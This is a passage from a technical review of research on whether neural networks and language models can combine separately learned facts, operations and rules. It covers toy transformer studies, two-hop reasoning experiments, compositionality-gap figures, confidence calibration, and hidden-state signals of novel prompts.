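The first term on the right is the average loss on *n* training examples, and *B* is the largest possible loss. Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, the distributions don't overlap, so Δ is 1. The right-hand side is then at least 2*B*, but the loss can never exceed *B*. The bound is true but can't be used to predict whether a model will fail on a new combination, so the conclusion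 depends on the experiments.

Zhao and colleagues wrote all the training data for their small models, so they could show that training on three pairings of two operations does not teach a transformer to treat the operations as independent. Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly. The experiments can't show how a model behaves after training on text that describes thousands of operations in many combinations.

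Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the same kind of data. LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% of the recombined examples right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%, so pretraining did not solve this version of the problem. However, the fine-tuning pairs were the only place the models could learn what the labels F1 and F2 meant. They might do better if a prompt described both operations in plain English. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract task may not capture the variety of natural language.

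### More combinations and larger networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, used far more combinations and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each of their tasks combines up to *K* modules from a set of *M*. In the main experiments, a module is a matrix of weights, and a task adds several matrices together to define a small network. Another network learns to predict the small network's output:

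$$y = \Omega\,\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k z_k\Theta_k x\Bigr)$$

Here *x* is the input, Θₖ is the matrix of module *k*, and *z*ₖ is the module's weight in the task, which is zero if the task doesn't use that module. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a matrix that all tasks share. The learning network receives *x* and a description of the weights *z*, and must predict *y* for combinations of modules that did not occur in training.

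Most of the learning networks were multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. Their predictions on unseen combinations improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks, and transformers needed fewer than perceptrons. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a general solution exists whose number of neurons grows only in proportion to *M*, while memorising every task would take exponentially more capacity. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution.

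More data helped only if it included the right combinations. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks did worse when some modules were absent from training, when the modules formed separate groups that never occurred together, or when a few modules were very rare. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt performance.

Redhardt and colleagues then tested whether the parts of a task can be read from the hidden activations. They trained a linear decoder to estimate each module's weight *z*ₖ as a weighted sum of activations, and tested it on unseen combinations. They gave the networks several kinds of task description, including some that hide the modules. They scored the decoder by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

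| Task description | Modules decoded from the description | Modules decoded from the third layer | Predictions on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A sentence naming the modules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Weights scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A linear decoder could find the modules in the third layer even when it could not find them in the description. This decoding score accounted for at least 94% of the variation in success on unseen combinations across networks trained on different shares of the possible tasks, and for 84 to 93% across networks of different sizes. In the networks that failed, the deeper layers had lost information about the modules even when the input directly included the modules' weights.

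This is a strong relationship between hidden states and success, but like the homomorphism error, the decoding score describes a whole network rather than a single answer. Training the decoder also requires knowing the true modules of many tasks. Redhardt and colleagues came closer to practical use by testing four image generators on prompts such as a request for an animal with fruit for eyes. The generators succeeded more often on the types of prompt whose parts were easier to decode, with R² between 0.49 and 0.76, but these results are also averages, in this case over types of prompt.

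The main experiments also can't show whether confidence falls on new combinations, because the networks output numbers, which Redhardt and colleagues scored by R², and give no probabilities for them. The modules in these tasks also add up, so their order doesn't matter, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' task, where the second operation acts on the result of the first.

### New sequences that compute old functions

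Pruthi and colleagues returned to ordered sequences and varied two properties of the training data. The first is composition equivalence, which means that two sequences give the same output for every input in a chosen set. For example, F1 F2 and F2 F1 are equivalent for all strings.

The second property is module coverage, or how similarly the training and test data use each operation. One measure compares how often each operation occurs at each of the *k* positions in a sequence:

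$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i} P_{\text{test}}(T_j=i)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(T_j=i)}{P_{\text{train}}(T_j=i)}$$

*P*(*T*ⱼ = *i*) is the share of sequences with operation *i* at position *j*. *D*_pos is zero when each operation is equally common at each position in training and test. In Zhao and colleagues' recombined condition, if the three training pairs are equally common, F1 is at each position in a third of the training sequences and in all the test sequences, so *D*_pos is ln 3, or about 1.1. It is infinite if an operation appears in the test at a position where it never appeared in training. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring operations.

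Pruthi and colleagues used two sets of six operations. In the first, each operation was a random letter substitution, and no two sequences were equivalent. The second had ordinary string operations, such as sorting or extracting vowels, and many of its sequences were equivalent on some strings. They made sequences of two to six operations and trained small transformers on a random 80% of the sequences of each length. Direct models were trained to output only the final result, while step-by-step models were trained to output the result of each operation as well.

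On unseen sequences of substitutions, models that answered directly scored 0% at every length, while models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect. When Pruthi and colleagues added an operation that does nothing, the models that answered directly became nearly perfect too. An unseen sequence could now be a familiar one with the do-nothing operation in a different place.

For the second set, they ran sequences of six operations on 1,000 strings and linked any two sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of the strings. They treated each group of sequences connected by these links as one class, then varied the share of test sequences whose class also had a member in the training data.

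| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Equivalence may not be the only cause of this increase. Sequences in the same class tend to end with the same operations, so withholding a whole class also withholds certain endings and changes the module coverage. The first set is better evidence that direct models depend on equivalence, because accuracy is still zero there even though a random split leaves the positions of the substitutions roughly balanced.

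Pruthi and colleagues then deliberately changed module coverage. As *D*_pos increased, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models also did worse on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training, where operations occur at different positions and have different neighbours.

The written steps were not always faithful either. With the ordinary string operations, step-by-step models sometimes reached the right answer through wrong intermediate results, as Zhao and colleagues' models did on F2 F1. With the substitutions, which have no equivalent sequences, the models were as accurate on the whole output as on the answer alone. Shortcuts through equivalent sequences therefore explain well why right answers sometimes followed wrong steps in the string operations.

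The effect of equivalence also appears in larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the outputs of Python programs, using nine test functions with six implementations each. If the fine-tuning data included four implementations of a function, accuracy on the others usually rose substantially. If the data included none, accuracy rose only slightly. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove the effect. But real programs differ in many ways, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. In all these experiments they report only accuracy, not output probability or entropy, so the zeros for direct models could be confident errors or uncertain guesses.

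### How far coverage explains the differences

Step-by-step models nearly always failed on recombined pairs in Zhao and colleagues' experiment and nearly always succeeded in Pruthi and colleagues'. Training covered similar shares of the possible pairs (three of four and 24 of 30), so the number of different pairs is a more likely explanation for the difference. With 24 pairs of six operations, each first operation has four different successors on average, so a model can't guess the second operation from the first. With three pairs of two operations, F1 has only one successor in training, so a model can guess the second operation whenever the first is F1.

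The effect of scale in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments also comes partly from coverage. Choosing three modules from 16 gives 560 combinations, and each module occurs in 105 of them. Choosing three from 32 gives 4,960, and each module occurs in 465. If training leaves out the same share of combinations from each set, each module still occurs with many more partners in the larger one. The networks that learned to copy only when the pool of segments was large enough fit the same pattern.

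The studies differ in their operations, output formats and networks, so comparing them is not a controlled test. An experimenter could test the explanation by training Zhao and colleagues' models on six operations and withholding a few of the 36 pairs. If accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed near zero, the number of different pairs could not be the main cause.

Direct models trained on the same sequences as the step-by-step models, so coverage does not explain why they failed on substitutions. The decisive difference was that they never saw the intermediate results. Training time may also have contributed. They trained for 100 to 200 epochs, or roughly 20,000 to 40,000 steps, whereas the network that chained invented facts took about 700,000 steps to master unseen pairs. Only longer training would show whether direct models can learn to combine substitutions without written steps.

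## Pretrained models asked to combine separately learned facts and concepts

The networks described so far learned only from data the experimenters wrote. A pretrained model has learned from trillions of tokens of other people's text, which may already contain a supposedly new combination. Before researchers can conclude that such a model has learned a composition rule, they have to argue that the combination was absent from a corpus they usually can't see.

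### How to argue that a combination is new

Researchers can test models on invented facts, which no earlier text could have combined. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned pretrained language models, or trained them further, on facts about fictional people. But a model may store facts from a short fine-tuning run differently from those it learned in pretraining, so a failure to combine them could come from the fine-tuning method. Balesni and colleagues reply that models show the "reversal curse" with both kinds of fact: a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer questions that start from B. This shared weakness is only limited evidence that models store both kinds in the same way.

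Other researchers use real facts and discard questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. For *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a question if the model still gave the right answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This removed 10 to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The filter catches guesses from part of a question, but it doesn't detect when a model has memorised the answer to the whole question. It can also discard questions that a model answers by real chaining, because the model might work out that "the spouse of Imagine" must mean the performer's spouse and then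 look up both facts.

A third argument relies on counting. In Skill-Mix, a 2023 test by Dingli Yu and colleagues, a model must write a short text on a random topic that shows several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor. With 100 skills and 100 topics, there are about 7.5 billion ways to choose five skills and a topic, so the training text is unlikely to contain an example of every combination. However, this is only a probability, and it can't establish that any particular combination is new. The number of combinations is also not very large compared with a modern corpus, since 4.6 trillion tokens make 46 billion passages of 100 tokens, and one passage can show many skills. A model can also give each skill its own sentence, which requires little combining.

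### The compositionality gap since 2022

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked models of the GPT-3 family two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often knew both facts but got the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with both facts right but the combination wrong}}{\text{questions with both facts right}}$$

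If a model can recall both facts needed for each of 60 questions but answers only 36 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%, the share it gets wrong. Venuto and Venuto summarise this early work as showing that making models larger did not solve the problem on its own.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap again with newer models and 18 tasks. Some tasks chain facts, such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth, and others chain operations, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contains ten solved examples and a new one to answer. The figures below combine four of the tasks, with 100 examples each.

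| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 49% |
| o4-mini, with reasoning | 18% |

In both open model families, the gap shrinks as the models grow, so size helps more than the GPT-3 results suggested. But each increase in size helps less than the one before, and Llama 3 did not improve between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model. The models that reason before answering have smaller gaps than others of the same generation. The difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini may also have other causes, because OpenAI has not published how the two models differ.

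Some of these errors may come from misunderstanding the task. A model given only book titles paired with years could take the years for publication dates. Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran versions with explicit instructions, but the figures above come from prompts without them.

Balesni and colleagues tested a larger set of models on Biran and colleagues' questions about real facts, using 1,500 randomly chosen questions per model and counting only those for which the model had learned both facts. The models did better when they could write out their reasoning. Many scored zero in most question categories without it, though the difference between answering with and without written reasoning seemed to shrink in larger models. Balesni and colleagues left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series because a user can't always stop these from reasoning before they answer.

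The newest models in both comparisons date from spring 2025, so the results may understate what current models can do without writing out steps. The results revise the earlier view that model size made no difference, but they don't show that the gap has closed. *Layer-Order Inversion*, from January 2026, still asks why large models fail on combined questions when they get each individual fact right, and whether they follow the two-step circuit found in small models.

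### Invented spouses and their birthplaces

In their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 people, each with a spouse, and gave each spouse a city of birth. The names are ordinary words that form a single token. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing. For 450 of these sets, the fine-tuning data included both the single facts and the combined question, with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, and the test asked for combinations that were not in the fine-tuning data, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" Each training question appeared in 30 different wordings.

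Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts almost perfectly after fine-tuning. They did well on new combinations of those facts when they could first write out the intermediate step, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in...". When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

A model that answers wrongly may still have partial knowledge, which would show if it gave the right city a higher probability than other cities. To check, Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on the correct answer (the negative logarithm of its probability) with the loss on an answer taken at random from another test question. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training for Llama and Qwen, the two models for which the researchers could calculate them, so the correct city was no more probable than a random one.

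This comparison doesn't show whether the models were uncertain. Suppose there are 100 possible cities. A model that gives each of them 1% has an average loss of 4.6 on both the correct and the random answers. A model that gives 90% to an arbitrary city and divides the rest equally has an average loss of 6.8 on both. Neither model favors the correct answer, but only the first model's output would show a user that it is uncertain. Distinguishing the two cases requires the probability of the model's top answer or the entropy of its output.

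The models failed much as the small networks did on the question about Ana's teacher, and their training was even less suited to learning the rule. The training data had one chain for every two single facts, and the two open models trained for only about 4,300 steps. Both figures are far lower than in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio of chains to facts may have been too low to push the models to learn the rule.

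They also tried to fix the failure by controlling what Llama's layers learned. If the model's only problem were that it stored some second facts in too early a layer, about half the pairs should be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. To enforce the order, they trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, then trained all layers on the combined questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Separately, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

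Zhang and colleagues repaired a small network in a similar way, and it worked, but they gave its upper layers the facts as hidden states, not as ordinary questions that contained the spouse's name. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents Hay one way when "Hay" is its answer and another way when it has to look up something about Hay. Fu and colleagues found such a mismatch in looped transformers.

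### Facts that share a document, and facts the model already knew

The same Llama model did better when the two facts were easier to connect.

| How Llama learned the two facts | Accuracy without written steps | Correct answer more probable than a random one |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | Chance | No |
| Both invented, next to each other in one document | Above chance | Yes |
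| Both invented, in one document with facts about ten other people and their spouses | Chance | Yes |
| First invented, second known from pretraining | About 20% | Yes |

The results for a shared document are weak evidence of chaining. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when Russ, Hay and Showing appear together, the model may learn that "Russ" predicts "Showing" and never use Hay. Without fine-tuning, Llama answered some questions correctly when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples, but this required only connecting the facts, not recalling them.

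In the third row, accuracy was no better than chance, but the correct answer still had a higher probability than a random one. So the output can contain some of the right information even when the model's top answer is wrong. Counting only correct answers would make the first and third rows look like the same failure.

For the last row, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama an invented fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked a question that combined it with a fact the model already knew, such as who created her favourite language. They used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so even perfect chaining would have given only about 65% correct answers. It answered roughly 20% correctly, a little under a third of that maximum. Some names may hint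 at an answer, since Virtanen is a Finnish surname and one example has Finland as her country of birth, but this would not help with questions about programming languages.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining, and they find it surprising that one real fact makes such a difference. In the small networks, only the second fact of a chain had to have appeared as a second fact during training, which suggests a more specific explanation. Text on the internet probably refers to Scala's creator in many indirect ways, while no text refers indirectly to Hay's birthplace. If this explanation is right, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, but the experiment tested only the opposite order.

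### Giving the model its own later state

Biran and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in six pretrained models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 3. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

They first tested whether the bridge entity was present at the last token of the first entity's name, here "Imagine". Their method, Patchscopes, inserts the hidden state into a different prompt, in which the model has to describe something, and checks whether the model describes John Lennon. Here too, finding the bridge entity was a poor predictor of a correct answer. Patchscopes found it for 46% of the questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly and 46% of those it got wrong. In the other five models, the two rates differed by at most 15 percentage points, and in Pythia 6.9B the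 bridge entity was found slightly more often when the model answered incorrectly.

When the bridge entity appeared may matter more. In LLaMA 3 8B, it first became readable at layer 8.9 on average in correct answers and at layer 11.9 in wrong ones. Biran and colleagues conclude that the model may identify the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, too late for the remaining layers to look up his spouse. But the bridge entity appeared later in wrong answers in only four of the six models, and the difference was often small.

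To test the idea more directly, they used back-patching:

1. The experimenter runs the model on a question and records the hidden state at one token in a later layer.
2. The experimenter runs the same question again and puts that state into an earlier layer at the same token.
3. The model continues from there and produces an answer.

This lets earlier layers process the model's intermediate result, much as in a looped transformer. For 32 to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. In these cases the model must have contained the facts it needed, since the experimenter added nothing from outside the question.

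The figures are an upper limit, because Biran and colleagues chose the layers after seeing which ones worked. A model with 32 layers allows 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one with 80 layers allows 3,160. With so many pairs to try, some may disturb the model in a way that happens to produce the right answer. Inserting states from unrelated questions would show how often that happens, but the study has no such control. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since a user wouldn't know which layers to choose.

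### Correct answers without a visible middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B, using only examples for which the model knew every step. Averaged over all tasks, the intermediate result showed up clearly when the model answered correctly and less clearly when it answered wrongly, but they found little evidence that the missing step caused the errors. The visibility of the intermediate result accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks.

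The model seems to use two methods. When it translates a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite appears in the middle layers. When it goes from a film to the director's year of birth, the director's name never appears, even in correct answers. A score of 1 means that the logit lens ranked the intermediate result first in some layer, and 82% of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The method depends partly on how the model's vocabulary vectors are arranged. The better a single linear map could predict a task's answers from its inputs, the less visible the intermediate result was (R² = 0.65). A detector that looks for the intermediate result would raise many false alarms on answers that the model reaches directly.

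The opposite problem arises when a hidden state contains information that the model's answers don't reflect. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the two for adjectives and nouns, using 12 models from the LLaMA 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Their three tests ask about different kinds of inference:

- AddOne asks whether removing or adding an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence. A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
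- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader noun. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- CompComb asks whether a compound names a kind of the thing it ends with. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

The models' answers varied greatly. On AddOne, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.6 out of 100, its instruction-tuned version 20.9 and the larger 14-billion-parameter model 12.6. Results from the hidden states were much more consistent. For the first two tests, Dhar and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the states, and for CompComb they compared the states by cosine similarity. All the models did better than a random baseline. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models represent how the words combine but don't reliably use this in their answers.

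Some of the poor answers may have a simpler cause, which is that the model gave the same answer to every item. On PLANE, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33. A model that always gives the same answer gets exactly this weighted F1 on a test with equal numbers of yes and no items, because the label it chooses gets an F1 of two thirds, the other gets zero, and the average is one third. On AddOne, three models from different families all scored 78.49, which also suggests a constant answer. Such models may have failed to follow the task format, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how they combine words.

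The comparison also favours the hidden states, because the classifiers were trained on correctly labelled examples and the models were not. A classifier could learn that "alleged" usually changes a noun's meaning without representing its effect on "thief". Dhar and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information. They also did not select phrases that were absent from the training data, so their results provide little evidence about how a model represents a new combination.

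### Recombining rules in ARC-AGI-2

Models that reason before answering now do well on some tests designed to require new combinations of rules. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second and apply the same change to a new grid. Many puzzles combine several rules or have one rule that depends on another. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

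Such an increase makes it hard to maintain that language models cannot recombine rules at all. But outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles the newer model was trained on, so they can't tell from the score how many of the combinations were new to it. The models also reason at length before they answer, and even the fine-tuned models could chain Russ to Showing when they did so.

### Stated confidence and the type of error

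None of these studies measured how confident the models were in wrong combinations, and the closest recent evidence covers errors in general. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it with written reasoning, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. Confidence here is the percentage the model gives, which can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 questions from a mathematics forum and 400 logic puzzles.

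The table below gives the ECE and the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 57% | 61% | 19.5 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 72% | 75% | 38.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 68% | 69% | 48.3 | 28.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 66% | 70% | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 50% | 79% | 18.8 | 10.8 |
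| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 77% | 70% | 34.1 | 47.2 |

Confidence was usually more informative after the model had solved the problem. But on logic puzzles, Claude's confidence became less informative and less well calibrated, so reasoning can also make a model more sure of its mistakes.

Unfamiliar facts hurt calibration more than unfamiliar wording did. When Kale translated the questions into Marathi, an Indian language with much less text online than English, calibration changed only a little. But on 201 new questions about local Marathi news, GPT-5.4's ECE before answering was 42.1, more than twice its value for the English trivia, and its AUROC was 52%, close to chance. The local questions also differ from the trivia in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

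Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers into knowledge gaps, where the model lacked the information or hedged; hallucinations, where it made up a fact or misused a theorem; and reasoning failures, where it reasoned badly without making anything up. Average confidence was highest for hallucinations (84% before answering and 76% after) and lowest for reasoning failures. The change in confidence from before to after answering did not differ clearly between the groups (p = 0.366).

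Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. Kale describes a hallucination as something the model "confidently generated" and counts hedging as a sign of a knowledge gap, so the annotators had already considered the tone of the answers. The groups may also contain different kinds of problem, since a model has more chances to invent facts in trivia questions and to reason badly in logic puzzles. The models could also write at most 450 tokens, and if that limit cut some solutions short, low confidence in them would have been justified.

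If a model writes out two correct facts and then combines them wrongly, its answer counts as a reasoning failure, the group with the lowest confidence. If the model answers immediately and names the wrong city for Russ's spouse, the same failure looks like an invented fact, the group with the highest confidence. Kale always allowed written reasoning, did not check whether the models knew the separate facts behind a wrong answer, and did not compare familiar combinations with new ones.

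## GPT-2 on invented technical phrases, and the effect of rare tokens

*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) compared GPT-2's hidden states on new and familiar phrases, which none of these other studies of pretrained models did. The hidden states had a slightly smaller norm on technical phrases that GPT-2 had probably never seen than on ordinary prompts. Korun reads this as a sign of low confidence. The difference is the most direct evidence so far that the novelty of a combination affects a model's hidden states, but rare words, the style of the text or the choice of prompts could also explain it.

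### Three proposed kinds of failure

The experiment tests a theory from an earlier paper, *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026). Korun starts from embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a standard algorithm can sort them into clusters. He used 40 clusters and represented each by its centre, the average of its members. He then proposed three kinds of hallucination.

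| Kind of failure | Supposed cause | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|
| Center-drift | The context gives little direction | Small norm, low similarity to the nearest clusters |
| Wrong-well convergence | The model settles on the wrong subject | High similarity to the nearest clusters |
| Coverage gap | The prompt needs a combination absent from training | Low similarity to every cluster |

This first paper covers the embeddings of 11 models but doesn't test any hallucinations. It found that rarer words in GPT-2 have embeddings with larger norms, which matters for the later experiments. Korun measured rarity by self-information, which is −log₂ *f* for a word that makes up a share *f* of ordinary text. A word that occurs once in a thousand words has about 10 bits of self-information, and one that occurs once in a million has about 20. He sorted GPT-2's words into groups by norm, and a straight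 line accounted for 95% of the variation in average self-information between the groups. Individual words can still be far from their group's average. In a small model called MiniLM, rarer words had smaller norms.

### Lower norms for novel prompts

For the main experiment, Korun used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. He wrote 15 prompts to trigger each kind of failure:

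- Weak-context prompts say almost nothing, such as "The" or "It is".
- Ambiguous prompts fit two subjects, such as "She picked up the bat and".
- Novel prompts combine technical terms, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" and "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups".

GPT-2 continued each prompt by 60 tokens, sampled at temperature 1. At every step, he recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. He measured the state's norm and its cosine similarity to the centres of 40 clusters of GPT-2's states on 25 ordinary prompts. In separate runs with the same prompts, he looked up the embeddings of the tokens GPT-2 wrote. He repeated both experiments with 20 random seeds.

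| Average over 20 runs | Weak context | Ambiguous | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the final hidden state | 245.8 | 243.6 | 237.3 |
| Highest similarity to any cluster of states | 0.9936 | 0.9933 | 0.9930 |
| Norm of the written tokens' embeddings | 3.112 | 3.112 | 3.223 |

The novel prompts had the lowest average state norm in 19 of the 20 runs. But their difference from the weak-context prompts was statistically significant in only four runs, and their difference from the ambiguous prompts in only three. After the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when a researcher makes several comparisons, these counts fell to two and one.

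Korun reports a median rank-biserial correlation of −0.28. Ignoring its sign, this correlation equals twice the AUROC minus one, so the AUROC is about 64% for averages over 60 states. Single states are harder to tell apart because their norms range from about 45 to 410, while the averages differ by only six to nine. The thresholds he set to catch coverage gaps flagged 14.8% of the states from novel prompts, 12.4% from weak-context prompts and 11.7% from ambiguous ones, so a warning based on them would be nearly useless.

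The embeddings showed a clearer difference, in the opposite direction. Their average norm was highest for the novel prompts in all 20 runs, and significantly higher than for the ambiguous prompts in 18. Korun's explanation is that GPT-2 writes rarer words after a technical prompt, and rarer words have embeddings with larger norms. A token's embedding is the same in every context, so this result can't show how the model processed a combination. He had predicted a signature in the hidden states and none in the embeddings.

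The hidden states were more than 99% similar to ordinary ones for all three types of prompt. Korun concludes that GPT-2 has no large-scale geometric sign of not knowing something. However, nearly all of GPT-2's final states point in similar directions, whatever the input, so a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that two states carry similar information. For example, the vectors (100, 5) and (100, −5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though their second numbers are opposites. If every state contains the 100, only the second number distinguishes one state from another.

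### Why 900 tokens are not 900 observations

Fifteen prompts with 60 tokens each give 900 hidden states per type. The states from one continuation are related, because its tokens share a topic, a style and much of their vocabulary. If the first 30 states after a prompt have low norms, the next 30 probably do too. Counting such related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it is the same mistake as measuring 15 people 60 times each and reporting a sample of 900 people.

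How much this matters depends on the correlation ρ between measurements from the same prompt. With *k* prompts and *m* tokens per prompt, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The 900 tokens are worth about 130 independent observations if ρ is 0.1, and about 30 if ρ is 0.5. A test that assumes 900 independent observations will therefore give significant results for many differences that could easily be due to chance.

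Korun avoided the problem by averaging the 60 values for each prompt and then comparing the 15 averages of one type with the 15 of another. He also ran the token-level tests to show how misleading they are. When he compared all 900 tokens of each type, the highest similarity to any cluster differed significantly between novel and ambiguous prompts in 80% of runs. With prompt averages, the difference was significant in 5% of runs, which is what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. He describes this as inflation by a factor of up to 16, which refers to how often the tests were significant, not to the size of the difference they measured.

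The same problem affects the runs, because all 20 use the same 45 prompts and a new seed changes only the text GPT-2 writes after them. If several of the novel prompts led to lists of references, and GPT-2 had low state norms when writing such lists, the novel prompts would have the lowest average in nearly every run even if novelty had no effect. The 19 runs out of 20 that show this pattern are therefore not independent evidence of an effect of novelty. They show that the result is stable for these prompts, but Korun goes further and calls the effect real and merely underpowered, meaning that the sample was too small to detect it reliably.

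### Thirty prompts and whitened states

Korun estimated that with 30 or more prompts per type, the norm difference would be significant in at least 80% of runs. In *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), Korun added 15 new prompts to each type and repeated the measurement. The average norms were 244.7 for weak context, 243.2 for ambiguous and 238.0 for novel prompts. After the Holm correction, the novel prompts differed significantly from each of the other types in four of 20 runs. The median effects were smaller than before, with AUROCs of about 60% and 58%.

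The correction makes this test stricter than the one his estimate assumed, but the estimate was also too optimistic. If prompt averages are normally distributed, an effect of the original size needs about 65 prompts per type for an 80% chance of a significant result. Judging by the two sets of averages, the effect also seems to depend on the choice of prompts. If the original prompts gave the same averages as before, the added novel prompts averaged only four to five units below the other added prompts, while the original novel prompts averaged six to nine units below the other original prompts.

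The main purpose of the follow-up was to remove the part that all states have in common. Whitening does this by subtracting the average state and rescaling what remains, so that ordinary states vary equally in every direction:

$$w_i = \frac{v_i^\top (h-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

Here *h* is a hidden state, μ is the average ordinary state, *v*ᵢ is one of the directions along which ordinary states vary, and λᵢ is their variance in that direction. Suppose ordinary states have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A state that differs from the average by 5 in the first and 1 in the second becomes (0.5, 2) after whitening. The second difference is more unusual, even though it is smaller before whitening.

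Korun estimated the average and the variances from about 2,400 states on 40 ordinary prompts and kept the 256 directions with the most variance. He then formed new clusters and again measured each state's highest similarity to any cluster. This similarity averaged 0.180 for ambiguous prompts, 0.172 for weak-context prompts and 0.168 for novel ones. After correction, novel prompts differed significantly from ambiguous prompts in eight of 20 runs and from weak-context prompts in only one.

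This pattern does not suggest that the states carry a mark of novelty. Prompts such as "The" and "It is" are among the most familiar ways to begin a text, so a measure of novelty should separate invented technical phrases from them at least as well as from ambiguous prompts. The states on novel prompts were also not noticeably farther from the average state than the others were. Their Mahalanobis distance from it within the 256 directions, which is the norm of the whitened state, differed significantly in only 5 to 10% of runs.

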